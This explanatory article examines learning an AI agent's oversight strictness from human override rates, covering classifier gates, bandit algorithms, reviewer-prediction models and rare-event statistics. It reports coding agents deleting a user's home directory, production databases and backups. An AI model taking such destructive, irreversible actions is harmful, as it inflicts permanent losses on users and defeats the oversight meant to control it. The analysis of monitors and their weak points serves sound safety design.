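# Learning from override rates when the worst outcomes are rare and irreversible

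## What does it mean to tune an oversight system from overrides?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and moving data between services. Some of these actions can do damage, so developers usually add a gate, a component that decides whether to allow a proposed action, block it or send it to a person for review. A gate's strictness is how much evidence of safety it requires before allowing an action without review.

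A natural way to set that level is to watch how often people overrule the system, then tighten oversight where they often refuse what the agent wants to do and loosen it where they approve nearly everything. Statistics and computer science have well-understood methods for this kind of learning, and they work for everyday mistakes. The hard case is catastrophic actions, which cause very large and permanent losses, when they make up perhaps one in a hundred thousand actions.

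### What a gate does

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, by default asks the user before every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The alternative, auto mode, uses all three of a gate's possible answers, in an order described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass automatically. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a classifier, a separate language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's bare commands and judges whether the user authorized the action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent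 stops and a person decides.

The simplest kind of gate gives each action a danger score and allows those that score below a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the gate stricter. Anthropic's classifier has no adjustable threshold, but its two stages show what changing one would do. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and it missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a second test set. The second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first has flagged. With both stages running, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a wrongful block does and how much a miss does, which these percentages don't measure. The second test set also had only 52 dangerous actions, because the agent had to attempt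 each one in a real session and somebody had to capture and label it.

### Overrides, and why designers want to use them

When the gate sends an agent's action on for review, a person, the reviewer, approves or denies it. An override is a human decision that reverses the system's. If an agent proposes to delete some old files and the reviewer says no, that denial is an override. A release is also an override, as when the gate blocks an upload to an unfamiliar address and the user, who owns the address, lets it through. Frequent denials are a reason to keep asking the reviewer or to start blocking outright, frequent releases are a reason to block less, and a long run of approvals is a reason to stop asking. The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that people reverse, so two denials in a hundred requests make a rate of 2%.

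The first reason to let an oversight system's strictness change is that asking for approval interrupts people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, its coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where the agent can work freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI had a second agent review them instead. It approved 713 and denied seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, which left three interruptions.

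People lose patience with 720 interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to Full Access, a mode in which the local environment enforces no restrictions, and users who write blanket permissions. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer could write, including deletions. Others approve commands whose consequences they do not understand. Anthropic also worries about fatigue, since Claude Code's users accept 93% of prompts. A very strict gate can therefore leave an agent with little supervision in practice.

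A second weakness of fixed rules is that the same action can be routine in one place and reckless in another. Publishing a change straight to the main copy of a program is normal for a hobbyist working alone but a serious breach in a bank. Anthropic therefore ships cautious defaults, including more than twenty block rules, and lets users edit them. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, so the user has to list the company's own servers and storage.

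Editing rules by hand takes effort, while overrides accumulate without extra work. Each override is also a judgment by someone who knows the setting. OpenAI already monitors user overrides as one of its measures of friction, and some of Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions come from sessions in which an employee had said no. In these accounts, engineers still make the adjustments. Frequency-based learning instead uses a rule to adjust strictness based on counts of past overrides or outcomes.

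### When the loss is permanent

On July 10, 2026, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that one of them had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. The agent was running in a high-autonomy mode in Codex and was supposed to be cleaning up. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reportedly got the value of $HOME, the variable for the user's home directory, wrong and ran a command that erases a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process after it had deleted many of the files. The command bypasses the trash folder, so any file without a backup is gone.

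OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, called "a handful of reports" of this kind. In his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode with the sandbox and automatic reviewer both off. The model tried to redefine $HOME to make a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that developers also saw the model delete entire production databases, which hold the live data a business runs on. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called the file deletions extremely rare and said they should not happen even in the unprotected mode.

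This account describes no hostile aims and no habit of deleting things. Someone who had watched the agent clean up temporary folders fifty times might have had no denials to count before the fifty-first cleanup went wrong. A good record with the previous model would also have been a poor guide, since eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone.

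On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company called PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Three days later the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That makes the episode a near-miss, an event that could have ended in catastrophe but did not, through chance or a late safeguard. A log of the agent's own actions would show the same completed deletion whether or not the data came back, because the recovery happened on Railway's side.

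### Learning a rate from counts

Designers find frequency-based learning attractive, and an example with a repairable mistake shows why. Suppose a gate sends every software installation to a reviewer, each review costs $1 of the reviewer's time, and reversing a bad installation costs $20. Review then pays for itself only if more than 1 installation in 20 is bad. The designer doesn't know the true share of bad installations but can estimate it by counting the reviewer's denials and assuming each one is correct.

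Bayesian updating is the standard way to turn such counts into an estimate. The designer starts with a guess, the prior, states how firm the guess is, and revises it as evidence arrives. For an unknown rate the usual prior is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work as if the designer had already seen *a* denials and *b* approvals. The starting estimate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the larger the sum *a* + *b*, the more evidence it takes to shift it. If the reviewer then denies *k* out of *n* installations, the new distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and the new estimate is

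(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

A designer who starts from a Beta(1, 19) prior expects 5% of installations to be denied, with the weight of twenty observations. If reviewers then deny two of 200 installations, the estimate falls to 3/220, or about 1.4%. An unreviewed installation now costs about 27 cents on average, against $1 for a review, so the gate can stop requiring review. If they deny twenty instead, the estimate rises to 21/220, or about 9.5%, and the gate should keep requiring review because an unreviewed installation costs $1.91 on average. Distinguishing the two cases takes $200 of reviews, and if the gate is relaxed wrongly, the error will become apparent after a few $20 repairs.

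While the designer is still updating their beliefs, the gate has to keep deciding what to do. Researchers study this kind of decision using the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines whose average payouts are unknown. On each turn, the gambler plays one and sees what it pays, but never finds out what the others would have paid. The gambler must choose between playing the machine that looks best, to earn money now, and trying a less certain one to learn more about its payout. A gate faces a similar choice between allowing an action and asking a reviewer about it. It gets the reviewer's verdict only if it asks; otherwise it sees only what happens after the action, which is usually nothing remarkable.

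Regret is the measure of how well a learner handles this. It is the total the learner loses, while learning, compared with the best available policy. If the best machine pays μ\* on average, and the machine chosen on turn *t* pays μ<sub>t</sub> on average, then regret after *T* turns is

R(*T*) = *T*μ\* − (μ<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>2</sub> + … + μ<sub>T</sub>).

If one slot machine returns 60 cents a turn and another returns 50, a gambler who spends 30 of 100 turns on the worse machine has a regret of $3. In the standard version of the problem, regret under good algorithms grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of turns, so the average loss per turn shrinks toward zero. The total never stays at zero, because the learner has to play the worse machine to find out that it is worse, which loses a few dimes in this case.

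### One company, a million actions

In an example with different stakes, a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a year. The base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are catastrophic, is 1 in 100,000. Each catastrophic action that goes ahead costs $10 million, none of which can be recovered. A review still costs $1, and for now the reviewer is perfect and stops every catastrophic action.

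The rule for when to skip review is the same as for software installations. If *p* is the probability that an action is catastrophic, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of a review, then skipping pays only when *pL* is smaller than *c*, which means

*p* < *c* / *L* = $1 / $10,000,000 = 1 in 10 million.

The true rate is a hundred times higher than that, so each unreviewed action saves $1 and costs $100 in expectation. The totals for a full year show how far the rate would have to fall before the company could sensibly stop reviewing.

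| Base rate | Expected catastrophes a year without review | Expected loss a year without review | Cost of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the true rate) | 10 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 million (break-even) | 0.1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | $100,000 | $1 million |

If the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, is one half, each review prevents half as much loss, so the break-even probability rises to 1 in 5 million. The true rate is still fifty times that, so review is still worthwhile.

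All of this would be easy if the company knew the true rate, but it has only a record of approvals and denials, and perhaps the results of some actions it allowed. Suppose it allows 10,000 actions without review (this number is its exposure). It saves $10,000 and takes on an expected loss of $1 million. There is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the experiment looks like a success. Otherwise, the company learns of the risk through a catastrophe that costs as much as ten years of reviewing everything.

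It could instead keep reviewing every action and count only the denials. About ten denials a year would be for catastrophic actions, but they would be counted together with denials over wrong file names and changes of plan. For software installations, 200 reviews were enough for the designer to distinguish a rate of about 1% from one of about 10%. Here the designer has to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. Can the designer tell from override counts which side of the break-even line an agent is on before a catastrophe happens?

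## How do override-driven learners work, and where do they succeed?

How much a gate can learn from its reviewers depends on how it uses their answers. The crudest designs only count the answers. Others try several levels of strictness to see which works best, or predict the reviewer's answer about an action before anyone asks for it.

### Counting good runs

Optimizely, a marketing software company, phases in guardrails on the agents its customers build as each agent completes more runs. According to its *Configure Execution Guardrails*, a new agent spends its first 20 successful runs in Learning mode, while the software records what a normal run looks like. For the next 30, the agent is in Watching mode, and the software flags unusual runs but lets them finish. After that, in Enforcing mode, the software can stop a run that differs extremely from the baseline. Failed and rejected runs don't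 count toward the total.

This counter gets stricter with experience. It stops nothing during the first fifty successful runs, which makes sense because a tool has to learn what is normal before it can detect odd behavior. But the guardrail therefore offers the least protection when the customer knows the agent least. A new version of an agent inherits the old version's baseline and does not go back to Learning mode, so the customer is relying on the two versions behaving alike.

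AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, the documentation of a control system for agents that manage computing clusters, describes a counter that relaxes human oversight as an agent's record improves. A new agent can only submit proposals, which engineers grade as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Once its accuracy over the last 50 grades reaches 70%, it may act, with a person approving each action. At 92%, and with at least 50 completed actions, human approval ends and only an automatic policy check remains. If accuracy later drops below 90%, human approval is required again. Under these default settings, an agent can graduate with four wrong diagnoses in its last 50, regardless of how much harm those four would have caused.

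AIP has two protections against this. An administrator can set a ceiling for each resource, so that a person keeps approving changes to a cluster's capacity, for example, no matter how accurate the agent becomes. AIP also leaves approvals out of the count, since an engineer on call at 2 a.m. may approve a change because the alarm is real, even though the agent has misread its cause. A colleague grades the diagnosis later.

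*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from developers' approvals and denials. After each one, the agent updates a small statistical model that also takes in the size of the change, how much other code it affects and whether it touches security. Five approvals on a minor utility file make the agent less likely to check in before editing that file in later sessions, while three denials on a file that other programs depend on make it more likely to. In a small test with invented developers, the agent checked in with a cautious developer on six of eleven edits and with a permissive one on four of eleven. It does not yet consider whether a change can be undone.

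### Strictness levels as slot machines

Someone has to pick a counter's thresholds, but a bandit algorithm can try different strictness levels and look for the one that succeeds most often. Suppose a gate for routine file edits has strict, medium and loose settings. For each edit, the algorithm picks a setting and scores it 1 if the edit turns out fine without a needless interruption and 0 otherwise. So far the medium setting has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the strict one in 400 of 1,000 and the loose one in 2 of 5.

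The counts come from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), which uses them to show what goes wrong when a learner always picks the setting with the best average so far. Such a learner would stay with the medium setting more or less forever, even though five trials give very little evidence about the loose setting, which could easily be better.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms deal with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each average. In the version that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents, called UCB1, a setting that the algorithm has tried *N* times by turn *t* gets the score

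average + √(3 ln *t* / 2*N*),

and the algorithm picks the highest score. Thompson sampling uses chance instead. It keeps a Beta distribution for each setting, draws one plausible success rate from each and picks the setting with the highest draw. Each setting's chance of selection then equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best.

| Setting | Successes / trials | Average | UCB1 bonus | UCB1 score | Chance under Thompson sampling |
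|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 / 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 | about 0% |
| Medium | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 82% |
| Loose | 2 / 5 | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.91 | 18% |

UCB1 tries the loose setting next. If that setting keeps succeeding 40% of the time, its bonus shrinks and the algorithm returns to the medium setting after about 120 total trials. Thompson sampling tries the loose setting about one time in five at first, and less often as failures accumulate. Neither algorithm tries the strict setting much, because it has already been tested enough. This behavior is sensible for file edits. But UCB1 favors the loose setting because little is known about it, which would be an alarming reason to relax a gate that guards a production database.

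The guarantees behind these algorithms also depend on assumptions. In the basic model of *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), every reward lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a fixed distribution, so nothing done on one turn affects the next. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), which models a person overriding an AI, uses a bandit model because it "removes physical state transitions" and so simplifies the analysis. In such a model, an agent that deletes a folder on one turn finds it intact on the next, which is a reasonable way to model edits under version control but not permanent changes.

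Meta has successfully used a bandit on a very large stream of human decisions. *Bandits for Online Calibration* explains that the company has many risk models that flag posts for human review, and that their reliability changes as violation trends change. A contextual bandit, which takes the features of each case into account, keeps recalibrating the models so that the more reliable ones carry more weight in a single ranking. Sinha, a research scientist at Meta, reports that this raised the company's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%. The bandit ranks posts for people to judge, which is a more modest task than deciding when people can stop reviewing.

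### Predicting the reviewer

A counter or simple bandit that treats each kind of action separately has to start from nothing whenever an agent does something new. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a gate that predicts the reviewer's answer, including for actions the reviewer has never seen. The model gives each action *x*, together with its context, a hidden score *f*(*x*) for how acceptable the reviewer finds it. The chance of approval is

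Pr(approve | *x*) = Φ(*f*(*x*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probit link, which turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, a score of 1 means 84%, and a score of 2 means 98%.

The gate receives only yes-or-no answers, so it has to infer the scores behind them. Ou does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the scores of any two actions move together. Ou's kernel multiplies three similarities: between the actions themselves (the tool, its arguments, whether the effect is reversible), between their contexts, and between their times, so that old answers gradually lose weight. If a reviewer approves writing a file to the source folder, the estimate for writing one to the test folder also rises. If a reviewer refuses a database command that deletes a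 table, the estimate for a command that only empties one falls. A tool unlike anything in the record keeps its starting estimate, which is set so that the gate asks a reviewer.

For a new action, the model estimates a score μ and a variance σ² that measures how uncertain the score is. The predicted chance of approval is about Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)). The gate allows the action if this chance is above an upper threshold, blocks it if it is below a lower one, and asks the reviewer if it falls between them. With thresholds of 90% and 10%, an action with an estimated score of 2 and a σ of 0.5 has a 96% predicted chance of approval, so the gate allows it. If the model's best guess about the reviewer's taste is the same but rests on less evidence, so that σ is 2, the chance drops to 81% and the gate asks the reviewer.

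Ou tested the design on simulated streams of 1,500 decisions, with six random seeds. The agent had 18 tools, and the reviewer grew more trusting over time until an abrupt reset halfway through. The gate learned for 560 decisions, and Ou then measured its performance on the next 490. It decided 68% of these actions by itself, and 97.3% of its automatic decisions were right. The false-allow rate was 2.4%. A comparison model that learned about each tool separately decided everything by itself and was right only 69% of the time. Sharing evidence mattered most for a combination the reviewer had never ruled on, writing a file to a test directory. The gate was right 98.7% of the time on that combination, against 66.7% for the comparison model.

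Over the last 940 decisions, the gate interrupted the reviewer 508 times. Asking about every decision would have meant 1.8 times as many interruptions. The reduction is useful, but the 68% falls short of Ou's target of 85–90%. Ou also chose the thresholds using the same 490 decisions that produced the 2.4% figure. On the final 450, with the thresholds fixed, the false-allow rate was 0.3%. Asking where the model was least certain was meant to teach it more than asking at random, but did not.

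The more serious limitation is that the gate learns to match the simulated reviewer's decisions. A false allow is an action that this reviewer would have refused, and the simulation doesn't record whether an action did any damage. A gate could therefore reach 100% accuracy by reproducing all of a careless reviewer's mistakes. Real reviewers make such mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an experiment by Yan with 113 people, in which a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. GitHub had a milder version of this problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, optimizing for acceptance could favor a high volume of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to measure how much suggested code people kept.

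### Rules learned from reported mistakes

Ou's gate receives an answer to every query, but many deployed systems receive user feedback only when something has gone wrong, and some of that feedback is mistaken. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) is designed for this situation. It leaves the underlying guardrail model unchanged and gives it a growing memory of rules. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the reported mistakes into general rules, such as one that people in confidential jobs may share public information. When similar cases have opposite answers, the system adds narrower rules to distinguish them.

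A general rule built on one report might be wrong, so LiSA doesn't use it until enough evidence supports it. LiSA models the accuracy of a rule with *s* confirmations and *c* contradictions as Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*), and finds the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. It starts using the rule when this value reaches 0.55. One confirmation gives only 0.22 and four give just under 0.55, so a rule with no contradictions needs five confirmations. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven. A simple success rate would give one confirmation out of one the same score as fifty out of fifty.

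Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of privacy and agent-safety cases, in simulated deployments of five to ten days with 50 or 60 cases a day. They scored it by F1, which reaches 1 only when every decision to allow or refuse is right. LiSA averaged 0.962, compared with 0.818 for the unaided guardrail. When they reversed 20% of the reported labels, LiSA still scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 for a version that used its general rules without waiting for evidence.

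This is good evidence that a gate can adapt to local norms quickly, even from unreliable reports. However, the simulation labeled every mistake at the end of the day, whereas a real user has to notice a leak before reporting it. The gate also requires only modest evidence for a rule. Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error of any general rule in use is at most 1 minus the threshold, plus 5%, or 50% at the default setting. A rule with five clean confirmations has an expected error of 1 in 7. This standard is reasonable for advice that is only one input to the guardrail model's decision. Kim and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold for each application, according to how harmful wrong permissions are relative to wrong refusals.

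In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require a person to approve each relaxation of oversight. Their system tracks how often people correct an agent's work, separately for each skill. To move up a tier, the agent's correction rate must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier. If the organization has a validated quality score, enough of the agent's work must also pass it. The promotion takes effect only after a person authorizes it and the system records it. Demotion happens automatically when corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

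This asymmetry is attractive because a mistaken demotion wastes some reviewing time, while a mistaken promotion could do much more harm. But it relies on the person who authorizes promotions knowing something that the correction rate doesn't show. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional test errors. Under their formula, an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted, since its rate could not fall. Their pilot study measured the quality of written answers, as judged by a language model, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and did not test the promotion rule.

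### Where this learning works

Frequency-based learning works best when errors are common, easy to see and cheap to reverse. Suppose an agent files customer emails and puts 5% of them in the wrong folder. Checking an email costs 50 cents of staff time, and dealing with a misfiled one costs $4. Without checks, misfiling costs an average of 20 cents an email, which is less than a check costs, so the company should stop checking. Checking would save money only if the agent misfiled more than 12.5% of emails.

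The company doesn't know the agent's error rate, so it checks the first 100 emails and will stop checking if it finds 12 errors or fewer. This test costs $50. An agent with a 5% error rate passes more than 99% of the time, and the company then saves 30 cents an email, which pays for the test after 167 more emails. An agent with a 20% error rate has only about a 1 in 40 chance of passing. If it passes, each hundred emails costs the company $30 more than checking them would have. About twenty of those emails go to the wrong folder, so somebody is likely to complain. Complaints would also reveal an agent that got worse after a model update.

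People's preferences can be quick to learn as well. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will let an agent access a piece of data. It was right 66.9% of the time with no history of the user's decisions, and one to four past decisions improved its accuracy by 10.8%. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time.

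This kind of learning can therefore remove most of the interruptions that lead people to switch oversight off. Russo and colleagues describe a similar divide in advertising. A website can show different banners to thousands of visitors and learn from every click, whereas a highway billboard stays up for months and a bad one is expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to agents by letting a gate learn to approve web searches if the user always does, while placing irreversible actions in a tier that requires explicit approval.

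### When one error is permanent

Ou's 2.4% false-allow rate counts reversible and permanent errors equally. Among 1,000 actions, it could mean 24 misfiled emails, at a total cost of $96, or 23 misfiled emails and one production database that nobody can restore.

Ten of the company's million actions a year are catastrophic, each costing $10 million. Ou does not define what the 2.4% is a share of. If it is a share of the gate's automatic decisions, a gate that decides 68% of the actions by itself would wrongly allow about 16,000 a year. If those include all ten catastrophic actions rather than none, the company loses $100 million more, but the number of wrongly allowed actions changes by less than 0.1%, which no realistic audit of average accuracy would detect.

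Suppose instead that the 2.4% is the share of refusable actions that the gate lets through, and that the gate recognizes catastrophic actions exactly as well as any others. It then allows 0.24 catastrophes a year, an expected loss of $2.4 million. Automating 68% of the reviews saves $680,000, so the expected loss exceeds the savings even on this fairly generous assumption. The gate might do better, because Ou's kernel takes reversibility into account and dangerous actions often look dangerous. It might also do worse, because dangerous actions can look routine, as when an agent that was supposed to be cleaning up erased Matt Shumer's home directory.

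The trouble comes from using the same threshold for every action. An action with a 95% chance of approval passes a 90% threshold whether the remaining 5% is the risk of a clumsy file name or a lost database. A designer could make the threshold depend on the possible loss. At the company's break-even rate of 1 in 10 million, the gate would have to require 99.99999% confidence that an action was safe. In Ou's model, that means an uncertainty-adjusted score of about 5.2, compared with 2 for 98%. A few hundred yes-or-no answers can show fairly well which actions a reviewer approves 95% of the time, but they contain almost no information about what happens once in ten million. Confidence that high would therefore come from the assumed shape of the curve.

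## How many uneventful actions show that a catastrophe is rare enough?

A designer who doesn't want to rely on an assumed curve can count uneventful actions instead. If the company lets its agent work without review and no catastrophe happens, that is some evidence that catastrophes are rare. A longer record is stronger evidence, but showing that the rate is as low as 1 in 10 million takes an enormous number of actions.

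### The rule of three

Suppose every action has the same probability *p* of being catastrophic, and no action affects the next. One action then passes safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* actions in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean actions, the designer wants to know how high *p* could still be. A common convention is to reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

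(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If an agent takes *n* actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. An agent whose true rate is above this bound would get through *n* actions without a failure less than one time in twenty. The chance that a particular agent's rate is below the bound also depends on what the designer had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

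A designer who used the 20 successful runs of Optimizely's Learning mode as evidence of safety would get an exact upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate (the approximation gives 15%). An agent that ruins one run in ten has a 12% chance of completing all 20 successfully. After 10,000 clean actions the bound falls to about 1 in 3,300, but the company in the running example should stop reviewing only if the rate is below 1 in 10 million. Showing that would take 30 million clean actions, or 30 years at a million actions a year.

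| Clean actions | Time at a million a year | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a clean record if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of a clean record if the rate is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 minutes | 1 in 7 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 1 in 3,300 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 16 weeks | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 1 million | 1 year | 1 in 330,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
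| 30 million | 30 years | 1 in 10 million | almost zero | 5% |

The row for 10,000 actions shows that a short record is weak evidence. An agent that will cost the company $100 million a year passes this test 90% of the time, and an agent a hundred times safer passes it 99.9% of the time. If the designer initially thought the two equally likely, the clean record should lower the probability of the dangerous one only from 50% to about 48%.

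An agent exactly at the break-even rate has only a 5% chance of completing the 30 million actions in the bottom row without a catastrophe. An agent therefore has to be much safer than the standard requires to have a good chance of showing that it meets the standard. An agent that causes an average of one catastrophe per 100 million actions would pass about 74% of the time.

### Finding the danger by causing it

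A trial can also have the opposite aim, which is to expose a dangerous agent quickly. If a catastrophe is the only thing that would reveal the danger, a trial of *n* actions exposes a rate of *p* with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This is the chance that at least one of the *n* actions is catastrophic, so it is also the chance that the trial causes a catastrophe. A larger *n* raises both the chance of finding the problem and the chance of causing a catastrophe. At the true rate of 1 in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 actions has a 10% chance of finding the problem, and a trial of 69,000 has a 50% chance.

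It takes about 300,000 unreviewed actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Running all of them would save $300,000 in reviews but cause three catastrophes on average, costing $30 million. A sensible company would stop at the first catastrophe, so the trial would last about 95,000 actions on average, with an expected loss of $9.5 million. The gambler learned the same kind of thing about the worse slot machine for a few dimes, but the company's expected loss is more than nine times the cost of reviewing every action for a year.

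The identity doesn't hold if the company can recognize the danger some other way. A reviewer who spotted every catastrophic proposal, stopped it and labeled it as such would let the company count these proposals without suffering the damage, and near-misses might also provide a warning. But the rule of three would still apply to the reviewer's count. Showing that catastrophic proposals are rarer than 1 in 10 million would take 30 million reviews without finding one. Those reviews would cost $30 million and amount to 30 years of the reviewing the company hoped to avoid.

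### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10<sup>−9</sup> per hour). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Yet the certification guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors, because its drafters had concluded that no available method could confirm with enough confidence that software met one.

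Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer could conclude from the best result a test can give, which is no failures at all. They assume that the program fails at a constant rate λ per hour and that the test resembles real use. They also give the observer a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the observer's distribution for λ has density *t*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−λ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>. A program with rate λ survives another *t* hours with probability *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, and averaging this over the distribution gives

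Pr(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*<sub>0</sub> makes the probability one half, so however long the program has run without failing, this observer should give even odds that it will run as long again. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect a median of another billion hours before the first failure. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 114 years to accumulate those hours. After a thousand-hour test, which lasts six weeks, the formula gives the program about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million hours.

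For the company's agent, 10,000 clean actions would justify even odds that the next 10,000 will also be clean. At the agent's true rate, the chance is 90%. The formula gives a lower figure because it describes only what an observer who doesn't know that rate can conclude.

The flat prior is the easiest assumption to attack, since it gives absurdly high failure rates as much weight as low ones. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, so they also calculate what an observer must have believed before the test to conclude, after a thousand hours without a failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours. In one example, the observer must start with a 46% belief that the program will survive a million hours, and the test raises it to 50%. The observer would therefore need good grounds other than the test for nearly all of that confidence.

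Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so testers remove those first and leave the ones that rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch each failure they see in an agent face the same pattern, because they mostly see the common failures.

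### Driverless cars reach 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for driverless cars was no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

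Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate a death rate, rather than just set an upper limit on it. To get within 20% of the true rate, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, however rare they were. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The company with the AI agents would need to observe 96 catastrophes for an equally precise estimate, at a cost of $960 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

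Google's project became Waymo, a driverless taxi service, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was a little over 220 million at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so at that pace the company would have passed 275 million in early July. This doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo accumulated most of those miles by carrying paying passengers on public roads, which exposed people to the risk that the evidence was supposed to justify.

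Waymo's record is very good evidence about injuries. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. It had three crashes of the more serious kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the crash reports themselves and found, in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below the human rate over about 50 million miles. A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues at 56.7 million miles, summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

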